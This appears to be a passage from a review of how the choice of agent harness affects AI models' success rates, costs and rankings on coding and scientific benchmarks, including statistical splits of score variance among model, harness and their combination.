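Korolev (2026), in *Fryday #8*, reports the experiment with the widest range of harnesses. On SWE-bench Pro, GLM-5.2 scored between 23.2% and 52.4% across ten coding harnesses, and the small model Gemma 4 scored between 15.2% and 36.0%. The harness rankings for the two models had a correlation of −0.05, so a harness's rank with one model did not help predict its rank with the other. In Zheng and colleagues' results, by contrast, the six harnesses in the table ranked in the same order for GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6-flash. The SWE-bench Pro figures deserve less weight without details of how the experimenters connected each harness and how often they repeated the runs.

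Claude Code made little difference in the METR and Shandong experiments but did much better on CORE-Bench Hard, a set of 45 tasks about reproducing scientific results from published code. Synopticon Research's *Harness Effect* (2026) compares it on these tasks with CORE-Agent, a general harness from Princeton. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 35.6 percentage points higher with Claude Code, a gain of 16 tasks, and two older Claude models scored 24.4 and 17.8 points higher. METR used the same version of Claude Opus and found no advantage for Claude Code over a simple loop, so the gain on CORE-Bench Hard must depend partly on the tasks or on weaknesses in CORE-Agent.

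*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) compares the four harnesses that come with tau-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. In this small test, switching the harness changed a model's average reward by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it changed which models ranked highest.

On ComtradeBench, a data-collection benchmark, the original harness hid large differences between models. It retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result itself. Two leading models each scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. When the researchers left those decisions to the model and checked the submitted records against the true ones, eight models' scores ranged from 0 to 0.974 out of 1.

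Public leaderboards show gaps of a similar size, but their comparisons are not controlled experiments. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compares entries on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Claude Code and 76.4% in a harness from Meta-Harness, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.4% in Google's harness and 80.2% in TongAgents. The higher scores probably reflect some tuning to the benchmark, whereas Claude Code is built for all kinds of programming work.

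### Cost differences

The choice of harness can change the cost of solving a task even when it barely changes the success rate. In the Shandong experiments, GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts at hard tasks in Claude Code and 36 in OpenCode, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode.

One reason is the fixed text that a harness sends with every step. Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions take up 16,600 tokens, compared with 7,000 for OpenCode and 800 for mini-SWE-agent. Claude Code also keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the history. But mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the hard tasks, because the model took 141 steps in it, compared with 104 in Claude Code.

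Vats and Golev report by far the largest difference. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, OpenCode used 1.15 million tokens per solved task, about 40 times as many as Goose, which used 28,000. The Goose figure looks too low to be a full count. It implies about 13,500 tokens per attempt, or 750 for each of 18 turns, but a harness normally resends its instructions and the history on every turn. A total of 13,500 would be plausible for the last call alone. Vats and Golev say that differences in how harnesses count tokens probably explain part of the gap, so the factor of 40 is not a reliable estimate of the difference in price.

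Some harnesses include cached text (text the provider has recently processed and charges less for) in their count of input tokens, and others list it separately. The software in Arjmandi's study applied the wrong convention to deepagents and counted its cached tokens twice. The double counting and a second pricing error inflated the recorded cost of most deepagents runs five- to eightfold.

After the correction, deepagents cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's harness and 1.2 times as much as OpenAI's. The corrected total for OpenAI's models was within 4% of the amount deducted from the account. For Anthropic's models, 58 runs ended without a record of their usage, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3.

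Prices also depend on how a harness reaches the model. *Harbor Index*, a benchmark on the Terminal-Bench website, includes runs of open models in Claude Code through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers. These runs seldom got the discount for cached text, so they cost far more than runs of the same models in Terminus 2.

### Why the studies disagree

The table covers the studies whose designs are easiest to compare. The first four found little change, and the last three found a large one.

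| Study | Harnesses | Models | Limits on an attempt | Tasks and runs | Difference in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What Does a Harness Buy?* | Three widely used coding harnesses | Seven, from small open models to Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 minutes to 10 hours | 45 or 445 tasks, 1 to 3 runs | Mostly under 5 points, with exceptions of 9 and 14 |
| Arjmandi | Two companies' harnesses and a general one | Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both strong | 20 minutes | 80 tasks, 2 runs | 1.25 points |
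| Vats and Golev | Three widely used open harnesses | Two mid-range models | 15 minutes | 50 tasks, 1 run | 0 to 8 points |
| METR | Two companies' harnesses and METR's own | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, both strong | 8 or 16 million tokens | METR's task suite | Not significant |
| Zheng and colleagues | General assistants, one designed to save tokens | Three mid-range models | 1 hour | 350 tasks, 3 runs | 10 to 24 points |
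| *DeltaScience* | Two finished products, on scientific work | HY4, mid-range | 1 to 48 hours | 65 tasks, 5 runs | 11 points |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | Two research harnesses | Devstral-2, mid-range | History never shortened | 500 tasks, 10 runs | 29 points |

The studies that found large differences repeated their runs more often than most of the others, so too few repeats can't explain those differences. Noise is more of a problem for the small differences. The results from Arjmandi and from Vats and Golev are consistent with no effect, but also with an effect of 7 to 18 points. Only the Shandong study had enough tasks to rule out effects above 5 points, and only for some pairs.

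Model strength does not seem to explain all of the disagreement between studies, because some models appear on both sides. Strong models do predominate in two of the four studies that found little change. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash varied by less than 2 points across harnesses on the larger Shandong set and by 10 points in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. Qwen 3.6-flash varied by 24 points in that experiment, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B varied by about 5 on the larger Shandong set. These two are probably the same model or close relatives, since Zheng and colleagues cite the announcement of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B for Qwen 3.6-flash.

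*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) provides another such case. Its agents had to carry out series of change requests, each on the same code. GLM-5.3-Flash's completion rate for these series was 29 points lower in Codex than in mini-SWE-agent, and it also did clearly worse in the two other harnesses tested. Three stronger models mostly stayed within 5 points of their mini-SWE-agent results. In the Shandong experiments, however, GLM-5.3-Flash's success rates in three harnesses were within 6 points of each other. A poorly matched harness may therefore hurt a weaker model more, but such a model does well in several harnesses if they suit it.

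The choice of harnesses looks like the better explanation. Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent have many users and already work with a wide range of models. GenericAgent gives up some success to save money, and R2E-Gym came out of a research project on training agents. The general assistants were doing a job they weren't mainly designed for.

Some model-harness pairs also fail for reasons that have little to do with solving the task. *When Agents Fail* (2026) ran four models in four harnesses and recorded whether each run worked operationally, regardless of answer quality. In two harnesses, Kimi K2.7's share of working runs was about 20 percentage points lower than the averages for the model and the harnesses would suggest, and in the other two it was about 20 points higher. Developers could fix many such failures without making the model or the harness more capable.

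Training may create some of these mismatches. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites an experiment in which models trained on runs from one harness lost up to 29 points in another, while the original models' scores varied much less. The loss can be much smaller. DeepSWE-preview scored 34.4% in R2E-Gym, where its developers trained it, and 31.4% in Bjarnason and colleagues' minimal harness.

The gap between the best and worst harnesses also grows with the number tested. If the true effects of harnesses were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points, the expected gap would be about 5 points among three harnesses and 9 among ten. This accounts for a few points of the difference between the Shandong and SWE-bench Pro studies, but not for a gap of 29 points.

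Tight limits are unlikely to be the main reason these experiments disagree, although they can magnify differences, as in Lewis's experiment with a very small context window. The experiments by Arjmandi and by Vats and Golev allowed only 15 to 20 minutes and found small differences, while *DeltaScience* allowed a median of eight hours and reports a large one. Arjmandi graded whatever code existed when time ran out. With Claude Opus 4.8, deepagents reached the time limit in 32 of 160 runs, and 11 of those runs passed. Counting timeouts as failures would have lowered deepagents' score by about 7 points and put Anthropic's harness ahead.

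The effect of task type is still hard to separate from other factors. Most of the evidence for small differences between harnesses comes from repairing code, which a capable model can do with a shell alone. The Shandong researchers also found small differences on spreadsheets and data analysis, but they tested only one model. The large gaps on CORE-Bench Hard and *DeltaScience* come from scientific work, on which no one has yet compared the same three harnesses.

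A direct test would run GenericAgent, R2E-Gym and the widely used harnesses with the same models and tasks, under both tight and generous budgets, and repeat every run, but none of these studies did this. They also didn't test the strongest current models on tasks that take a person a week, where the quality of a harness's memory and error recovery might matter much more than in a short bug fix.

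## Whether stronger models depend less on their harness

These results would be compatible if harness gaps are large mainly for weaker models and shrink as models improve. A strong model makes fewer formatting errors for the harness to catch, and it can plan in its reasoning without the harness requiring it to. If the gaps do shrink, measurements on the model alone should predict agent scores better with each generation.

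Several earlier results fit this idea. On SWE-bench Verified, the best public harness beat a simple one by much less with Claude Opus 4.5 than with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Kim and colleagues' new tools helped GPT-5-nano far more than GPT-5. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the weakest model had by far the largest gap.

But the gap in percentage points between two harnesses can grow or shrink as models improve, even if the better harness helps every model equally. Suppose it adds one logit to every model's ability. A score of 10% would rise to 23%, a score of 38% to 62%, and a score of 90% to 96%. As models improved, the gap would therefore grow on a hard benchmark, where scores are low, and shrink on an easy one, where scores are high.

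### Ramp's comparison

The clearest recent evidence for a shrinking gap comes from Ramp, a financial software company. It ran coding models both in their developers' own harnesses and in a generic harness that offered only a shell. The blog post *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) compares the results for 13 models with their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a capability index similar in purpose to Epoch's. The table shows the three largest losses and the three best results in the generic harness.

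| Model | Index score | Own company's harness | Generic harness | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |

These six models make the trend look stronger than it is. A straight line through them explains 54% of the variance in the changes, but a line through all 13 explains only 30% (p = 0.051). With only 13 models, the correlation between index score and change could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.85.

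Run-to-run noise is a smaller worry. All 12 scores in the table are multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 attempts per model in each harness. If a rerun changes 13% of results, as it did on hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, the change in a model's score between harnesses has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the losses of 9 to 10 points are almost certainly real. Claude Opus 5.5's gain may be partly luck, since it is the best of 13 results.

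The effect of a model's strength is harder to separate from the effect of the company that made it. GPT-6.1 Terra scores twice as high on the index as GPT-6 Luna, but both lost 9.8 points. Muse Wonder is about level with Terra on the index but lost almost nothing. The two strongest models in the table are Anthropic's, so Anthropic's training or harness could explain their results just as well as their strength could. Each company also uses a different harness, so a small loss could mean either that the model adapts well to a plain shell or that its company's harness adds little.

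### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The best-known evidence against a shrinking gap comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which researchers at Princeton built to compare models using the same benchmark, environment and harness. They wrote a standard harness for each benchmark and also ran models in a general one meant for all of them. The leaderboard also reports cost. For example, its *SWE-bench Verified Mini* page plots each agent's accuracy against the cost of its tokens.

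CORE-Agent was the standard harness for the scientific tasks of CORE-Bench Hard. In December 2025, the researcher Nicholas Carlini told the leaderboard's team that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better in a harness based on Claude Code. The team confirmed this in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* and gave results for three older models.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
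| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | about 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Claude Opus 4.5 did far better than Claude Opus 4.1 in Claude Code, but in CORE-Agent it solved about four fewer tasks. The CORE-Agent scores alone would have suggested that it was no better at this work. The four-task gap could be chance, but the effect of changing the harness differed between the two models by about 45 points, which is far too much for run-to-run noise.

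The team then found grading errors, and correcting them raised Claude Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code from 78% to 95%. They had checked the Claude Code answers by hand, so the 95% isn't comparable with the 42% in CORE-Agent. Most of the errors had gone unnoticed because weaker agents rarely got far enough to trigger them. Such errors can hide part of a strong agent's advantage and make a harness gap look smaller than it is.

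The team was unsure why Claude Opus 4.5 gained so much. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered a stronger one. METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 did about as well in a simple loop as in Claude Code fits the second explanation somewhat better, because a simple loop gives few instructions. If that explanation is right, a stronger model needs less help from its harness but can be hurt more by unnecessary help.

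Donahue (2026), in *The Harness Moves the Score*, looked for a trend across 64 pairs of results, most of them from the leaderboard. Each pair compares one model's scores in two harnesses. The median gap between the two scores was 15.6 points, but it varied by benchmark, from 8 points on a set of web tasks to 31 on SWE-bench Verified Mini. The largest gap was also on SWE-bench Verified Mini, where o4-mini scored 6% in the leaderboard's general harness and 54% in SWE-agent.

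The gaps did not shrink as models got stronger. Among the 44 pairs whose models had an Artificial Analysis index score, the gap grew by 0.24 points for each index point, or about 8 points from the weakest model to the strongest. Across all 64 pairs, it grew by 2.6 points with each later year of release.

These slopes are weak evidence that harnesses matter more for stronger models. The pairs mix different harnesses and benchmarks, and on hard benchmarks the weakest models score too low in any harness to show a large gap. For the pairs from SWE-bench's own records, Donahue compared each model's lowest-scoring system with its highest. Newer models have more submissions, which tends to widen that range. Donahue also concludes that Claude Code beat CORE-Agent with every Claude generation tested and that newer ones gained more, but leaves Claude Opus 4.1 out of the analysis. Even so, if gaps had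 been shrinking quickly, some sign of it should have appeared in a collection of this size.

### A prediction made in advance

Starace tested the hypothesis more directly. Before collecting any data, Starace published the prediction that stronger models would have smaller gaps between harnesses. Starace then ran five models on GAIA in three harnesses: a simple loop, one that wrote a plan before acting, and one that divided the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer. The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst harness, excluding the runs that the software fault affected.

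| Model | Gap on easier questions (points) | Gap on harder questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

On the easier questions, the three Claude models followed the prediction exactly. On the harder questions, the strongest Claude model had the largest gap. The harness barely affected GPT-5.5 at either difficulty level, but in Ramp's comparison the OpenAI models lost the most and the Anthropic models lost almost nothing. Sensitivity to the harness therefore doesn't seem to depend consistently on which company made the model.

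The harnesses also differed in their tools. The simple loop had an interactive web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. In Starace's statistical model, the two harnesses that shared tools raised Claude Opus 4.7's ability over the simple loop by nearly equal amounts, 1.20 and 1.29 logits. Much of the 28-point gap could therefore come from the tools. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, and a harness that forces a model to plan may help much less when the model can reason at length by itself.

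The five models in Starace's experiment were all available at the same time, as were the models in most other experiments that test several models in several harnesses. The weaker models in these experiments are often smaller rather than older. A small new model and a large old one may depend on their harnesses for different reasons, since the new one has probably had much more training in using tools. The four Claude models on CORE-Bench come closest to a series of generations tested in the same two harnesses, but Anthropic released them within about six months of each other.

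For tasks other than ordinary bug fixing, the CORE-Bench and GAIA results give forecasters no good reason to expect a strong model to score about the same in different harnesses.

### Training a model inside its harness

Post-training could make a model depend more on one harness even as the model gets better. During reinforcement learning, the model is trained in a particular harness and can learn behaviours that suit only that harness, such as relying on its tool names, its edit format and the amount of output it returns.

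In the `kernS` task, a model that had practised with a particular editing tool could easily change the faulty line with that tool, but in mini-SWE-agent it would have to write a shell command instead. If each such command had a 5% chance of going wrong, a run with ten edits would have a 40% chance of at least one bad edit. A strong model would notice and repair many of these errors, but doing so would take extra steps.

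Developers can also train a model to depend less on any one harness. Ornith (2026), which makes open models, has its model write a separate harness for each training task and then practise in it. This variety might teach the model to work in unfamiliar harnesses. The company's largest model scored 86.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but finding out whether the variety had that effect would require comparing the same model in several harnesses.

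The 29-point loss cited in *What Does a Harness Buy?* is the most direct evidence for this mechanism. The training probably caused that loss, because the original models varied much less between harnesses. Outsiders don't know which harnesses companies used to train the leading closed models, so they can only check whether a model does best in its own company's harness.

So far, the results don't show that models consistently perform better in their own company's harness. Arjmandi found no such advantage on average for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. Runta's *FrontierHarness Eval* ran Kimi K3 in 12 configurations of nine harnesses, starting every run from an identical machine state. With about 30 attempts per configuration, the model succeeded 17 times in its own company's harness, 20 times in OpenAI's Codex and 19 times in Claude Code. Differences of two or three successes are well within chance,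 but they give no sign that Kimi K3 works best in its own company's harness.

The CORE-Bench results fit the training explanation only partly. If Anthropic had tuned its 4.5 models much more closely to Claude Code, both should have gained far more from it than the older models did. Claude Opus 4.5 did, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 18 points compared with Claude Sonnet 4's 14, a difference of about two tasks. *How good is your harness?* reports that some harnesses suit some models better than others on Terminal-Bench 2.0, but a model can work well with a harness it wasn't trained with.

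The leaderboard's team had assumed that models and harnesses were only loosely connected, so that one standard harness would be fair to every model. After the CORE-Bench result, they began to consider choosing harnesses to suit particular models. That would better estimate what each model can do, but it would make models harder to compare, because differences between harnesses would again affect the scores.

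### A reversal in robustness

A harness can also change how well a model copes with unfamiliar code. In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) rewrote code without changing its behaviour and measured how much agents' resolve rates fell. Some rewrites were ordinary, such as renaming a variable or swapping the two branches of a condition. Others added decoys. For the `kernS` bug, a decoy could be an unused method, also called `kernS`, that would turn up when the agent searched for the name in the bug report.

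The researchers tested four models in both mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro. Each agent attempted each task 20 times with the original code and once with each of 20 rewritten versions, making 17,280 runs. Resolve rates were lower on the rewritten code in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and six of these drops were statistically significant.

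On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3.6-27B was the most robust of the four models in mini-SWE-agent, losing only 0.2 points, but the least robust in OpenCode, losing 5.2. The difference between those two losses has a standard error of 2 to 3 points, by a rough calculation from the number of runs. The reversal is suggestive but not certain, especially since the researchers picked it from many possible comparisons.

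Claude Opus 4.5 had the largest loss in the study, 6.7 points on SWE-bench Pro in mini-SWE-agent, but it lost the least of the four models on the same benchmark in OpenCode. Being a stronger model therefore didn't keep its loss small in every harness. However, Mahmud and colleagues had chosen tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 could solve, which may have left its score more room to drop, and three tasks accounted for about two-thirds of the 6.7 points.

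The simpler harness, mini-SWE-agent, was more robust on average. Across the four models, it lost 1.25 points on SWE-bench Verified and 1.88 on SWE-bench Pro, while OpenCode lost 1.65 and 3.65, even though OpenCode solved slightly more SWE-bench Pro tasks with the original code. To predict how an agent will cope with an unfamiliar codebase, a forecaster therefore needs to test the model in the harness people will use.

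## Splitting score variance among model, harness and their combination

In the robustness experiment, Qwen 3.6-27B lost the least of four models in one harness and the most in another. This is an interaction, meaning the effect of the harness depended on the model. A variance split estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from such interactions, how much from the model alone, and how much from the harness alone.

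### A two-by-two example

Suppose two models each run in two harnesses, with these invented resolve rates:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 66 | 68 |
| Model B | 50 | 34 | 42 |
| Average | 60 | 50 | 55 |

Model A averages 13 points above the overall mean of 55, and model B averages 13 below it. Harness 1 averages 5 points above the mean, and harness 2 averages 5 below it. If these effects added up, model A would score 55 + 13 + 5 = 73 in harness 1. It scores 70, so the combination has an effect of −3. The same calculation gives +3 for model A in harness 2, +3 for model B in harness 1 and −3 for model B in harness 2. Scores are 10 points higher in harness 1 on average, but the difference is only 4 points for model A and 16 for model B.

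The squared effects are 13² = 169 for the model, 5² = 25 for the harness and 3² = 9 for their combination. They add up to 203, the variance of the four scores, so the model accounts for 83% of the variance, the harness for 12% and the combination for 4%.

Variance shares are based on squared effects, so they make the largest effect look even larger. The model effect is 2.6 times the harness effect, but its share of the variance is almost seven times as large. The harness share is only 12%, but it corresponds to an average gap of 10 points between the harnesses.

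### Larger tables and repeated runs

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, give the formulas for a table of any size. Suppose *M* models each run *S* times in each of *H* harnesses. The score of one run is

*y* = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ + ε

where μ is the overall mean, αₘ is the model's average minus μ, and βₕ is the harness's average minus μ. The pair effect γₘₕ is the pair's average minus (μ + αₘ + βₕ), and ε is the difference between a single run and its pair's average. Each source contributes a sum of squares:

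- model: *H* · *S* · Σαₘ²
- harness: *M* · *S* · Σβₕ²
- pair: *S* · Σγₘₕ²
- run-to-run variation: Σε²

If every model runs in every harness equally often, the four sums add up exactly to the total squared deviation of the scores from μ. Dividing each sum by that total gives its share of the variance.

With only one run per pair, ε is always zero and the pair effect includes any chance variation. Suppose each score in the two-by-two table came from a single run and varied by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as is typical on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. A pair effect would then have a standard error of 0.75 points, so an effect of 3 points would almost certainly be real. On 50 similar tasks, the standard error would be about 2.4 points, and the same effect could easily be due to chance.

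Averaging several runs reduces the effect of luck but doesn't remove it. If identical runs have a variance of σ², luck adds (*M* − 1)(*H* − 1)σ² to the pair's sum of squares on average. A researcher can estimate σ² from repeated runs as Σε² / (*MH*(*S* − 1)) and subtract the part due to luck.

Wang and colleagues ran a balanced experiment of this kind on medical work. They ran five open models, with 26 to 120 billion parameters, in five harnesses: Claude Code, Codex, Hermes, OpenClaw and ZeroClaw. Each model-harness pair attempted 107 tasks three times, for a total of 8,025 attempts. They calculated the shares of score variance separately for four kinds of task.

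| Kind of task | Model | Harness | Pair | Run-to-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical calculations | 73% | 5% | 10% | 12% |
| Finding facts in long patient histories | 47% | 25% | 14% | 13% |
| Processing clinical data | 36% | 10% | 14% | 40% |
| Using hospital web portals | 73% | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| Average | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% |

The paper's "harness share" is the sum of the harness and pair columns, and averages about 24%. But luck inflates the pair column: with five models, five harnesses and three runs per pair, it should add about 32% of the run-to-run share. That is about half of the average pair share of 12%, and nearly all of the 14% pair share for processing clinical data, where agents rarely succeeded. After subtracting luck from every column, the average split is about 77% model, 15% harness and 8% pair.

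Much of the harness effect came from whether the agent gave an answer at all. For the calculations and the patient histories, Wang and colleagues compared the harnesses on questions that all five had answered. In eight of ten combinations of model and task type, the harnesses' average scores differed by only 0.02 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The share of questions answered differed by as much as 54 percentage points.

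A small fix to a harness can therefore change the split. When the researchers switched on a ZeroClaw feature that reminds the model to file its answer, one model's score on patient histories rose from 0.42 to 0.51. Before the main experiment, they had also raised some default limits, such as ZeroClaw's limit on rounds of tool calls, which went from about 11 to 200. With the original limits, the harness's share of the variance would probably have been larger.

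### The split on public leaderboards

Leaderboards have far more agents than any controlled experiment, but most of the possible pairs are missing, so the sums of squares no longer add up. Bulut instead fitted a mixed model to individual task results:

ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = model effect + harness effect + pair effect − difficulty

This is Rasch's formula with the agent's ability split into three parts, for the model, the harness and their combination. The mixed model treats each kind of effect as a set of random draws from a normal distribution centred on zero. A fitting program estimates the variance of each distribution, and each part's share is its variance divided by the sum of the three. Task difficulty has its own variance, which Bulut leaves out of the shares.

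Converting scores from points to logits can change the pair share. In the earlier example, a harness that adds one logit to every model raised two of the scores from 38% to 62% and from 90% to 96%. In a two-by-two table of those four scores, the pair share is 4% in points but almost zero in logits.

| Runs included | Models | Harnesses | Model share | Harness share | Pair share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
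| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 111 | 65 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 109 runs with one disclosed model | 59 | 39 | 68% | 24% | 7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, connected core of 35 runs | 10 | 10 | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 runs | 55 | 45 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, connected core of 98 runs | 26 | 18 | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The 38% in the first row is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one harness, and 39 of the 65 harnesses ran only one model. Some of this is unavoidable, since 34 runs had no disclosed model and Bulut counted each as a separate model. Altogether, the runs cover only about 2% of the possible model-harness pairs.

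Suppose a model appears only in a harness that no other model used, and the agent's ability is one logit above average. The data fit equally well whether that logit comes entirely from the model or entirely from the harness. The program divides it in proportion to the three estimated variances, giving about 0.53 to the model, 0.38 to the harness and 0.09 to the pair. Because an isolated run like this fits whatever split the program already has, adding hundreds more would not make the split any better supported.

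Bulut therefore also analysed a connected core, in which every model had run in at least two harnesses and every harness had run at least two models. Bulut found the core by repeatedly removing any run whose model or harness did not meet this condition, until all the remaining runs did.

The core gives a more trustworthy but rough split, with intervals of 54% to 93% for the model, 2% to 39% for the harness and 2% to 14% for the pair. With only ten harnesses, Bulut could not establish that the harness effect in the core is above zero (p = .11), because pair effects can look fairly similar to a harness effect.

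The model's share is higher in the core mostly because the estimated spread of model abilities is wider there, which depends partly on which models are in the core. The model variance triples from 1.66 to 5.11. If it had stayed at 1.66, the model's share in the core would be 59% instead of 81%. The harness variance falls only from 1.19 to 0.85 and the pair variance barely changes, so the higher model share doesn't mean that harnesses matter much less in the core.

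The estimates are more certain for Terminal-Bench 2.0, because more than half of its models appear in several harnesses and most runs include five attempts per task. Across all 143 runs, the intervals for the share of score variance are 82% to 93% for the model, 4% to 14% for the harness and 2% to 6% for their combination. The harness variance is 0.22, much smaller than on SWE-bench Verified. One possible reason is that the Terminal-Bench runs cover only October 2025 to May 2026, while the SWE-bench runs go back to 2023, when harnesses were cruder.

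Bulut tested the method on 160 simulated leaderboards, and the program recovered the true variances fairly well. However, each simulation included at least 30% of the possible model-harness pairs, far more than the real leaderboards do. As a second check, Bulut estimated the Terminal-Bench model effects without using any runs in Terminus 2, the reference harness. For 25 models, these estimates correlated at .95 with the models' abilities in Terminus 2.

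Data errors can badly distort the split. Bulut started with 168 SWE-bench runs and compared the task-by-task files with the submitters' reported scores. Gemini 3 Pro had a reported score of 69.6% in mini-SWE-agent, but its file listed every task as unresolved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reported score in the same harness was 52.8%, but the score in its file was 10.2%.

Including these two runs increased the pair variance more than fivefold, from 0.29 to 1.67. Both models and mini-SWE-agent appeared capable in other runs, so the program could attribute the very low scores only to extreme pair effects. If the model and harness variances had stayed the same, the pair share would have risen from 9% to 37%. Only 41 of the 168 runs had a reported score to check against, so similar errors could remain in the other 127.

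### Whether model and harness effects simply add

The combination of model and harness accounts for a small share of score variance in most of these results, but researchers disagree about whether it can be ignored. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) leave it out in *Agent Psychometrics*. Their formula for an agent's ability adds its model's ability and its harness's ability, which they describe as independent.

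They tested this on SWE-bench Verified by hiding some task results and predicting them. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a formula gives a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure. The sum had an AUC of 0.939. Giving each model its own sensitivity to harnesses, in case stronger models depend less on them, did not change the AUC.

This is weak evidence for additivity because the test barely distinguishes between very different formulas. Using only the larger of the two abilities gave an AUC of 0.937, and so did using only the smaller one. Bulut's results suggest this is because most of the accuracy in predicting individual results comes from knowing which tasks are hard, so even a poor formula for the agent's ability does well.

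Bulut tested additivity more directly by fitting the mixed model with and without pair effects and measuring how much worse the fit was without them. The test statistic was 228 for all SWE-bench runs, 185 for the SWE-bench core and 181 for the Terminal-Bench core. It would rarely exceed 4 if abilities were exactly additive.

The test rejects exact additivity, but the pair effect includes both true interaction between model and harness and differences not shown in the labels, such as a newer harness version or more attempts. Luck on individual tasks explains little of the pair effect. The formula already allows for this luck, which gives a typical run's ability a standard error of only 0.14 logits, compared with a standard deviation of 0.54 logits for the pair effects.

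In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for interactions between specific models and harnesses on SWE-bench Verified. For each comparison, they took two models that had both run in the same two harnesses, measured the score gap between the harnesses with each model, and subtracted one gap from the other to get a contrast. In the two-by-two example, the gaps are 4 and 16 points, so the contrast is 12 points. Six of the nine contrasts were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

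In one comparison, a harness from the software company EPAM beat SWE-agent by 95 tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but by only 51 with Claude Sonnet 4. In two others, the research harnesses Agentless and AutoCodeRover did worse than EPAM's with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but clearly better with GPT-4o, solving 38% to 39% of tasks compared with EPAM's 26%.

Changes to EPAM's harness might account for both reversals. Three EPAM submissions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks, and Liu and colleagues used the average, 263. Combining their contrasts with Bulut's scores suggests that the two research harnesses solved about 5 to 30 fewer tasks than that average, so both would have easily beaten the weakest EPAM submission. If GPT-4o ran in a version of the harness like the one behind that submission, the apparent interaction could be due to differences between versions. EPAM's results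 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet are also used in at least three of the nine contrasts, so the tests are not independent.

Liu and colleagues also fitted an additive formula to the scores of 20 pairs of models and harnesses, and it explained 98.9% of the variance. This is weak evidence for the formula, because it had 16 adjustable parameters for only 20 scores. The fitted effects ranged over 37.6 points for harnesses and 47.9 for models. These ranges are much closer together than in Bulut's core, but they are poorly determined too, because there were so few more scores than parameters.

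The combination of model and harness can explain a small share of the variance and still often reverse rankings. To reverse the order of two harnesses, the combination's effect only has to outweigh the difference between them, which is often small. If all effects were normally distributed with the variances from Bulut's SWE-bench core, two randomly chosen harnesses would rank in opposite orders for two random models about 24% of the time. Two random models would swap places between two random harnesses only about 11% of the time. Bulut found that models swapped places in 2 of 15 real comparisons, or 13%. With the Terminal-Bench variances, the calculation gives 26% for harnesses and 9% for models.

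The three papers therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Model and harness effects do not add exactly for the submitted agents, but additivity is a good enough approximation to predict the scores of many untested pairs. It is less reliable for choosing between two harnesses for a particular model. Ge and colleagues warn that their assumption may stop holding as more companies train models together with specialised harnesses.

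Even modest effects from the harness, or from its combination with the model, can decide the order at the top of a leaderboard, where scores are close. Liu and colleagues found that the top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified were within 8.8 points of each other. For models run in at least two harnesses, the median gap between the best and worst harness was 15.6 points. The top ten submissions all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, so their order depended on the other 164. None of the 29 pairs of adjacent submissions in the top 30 differed significantly.

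### Counting the tasks

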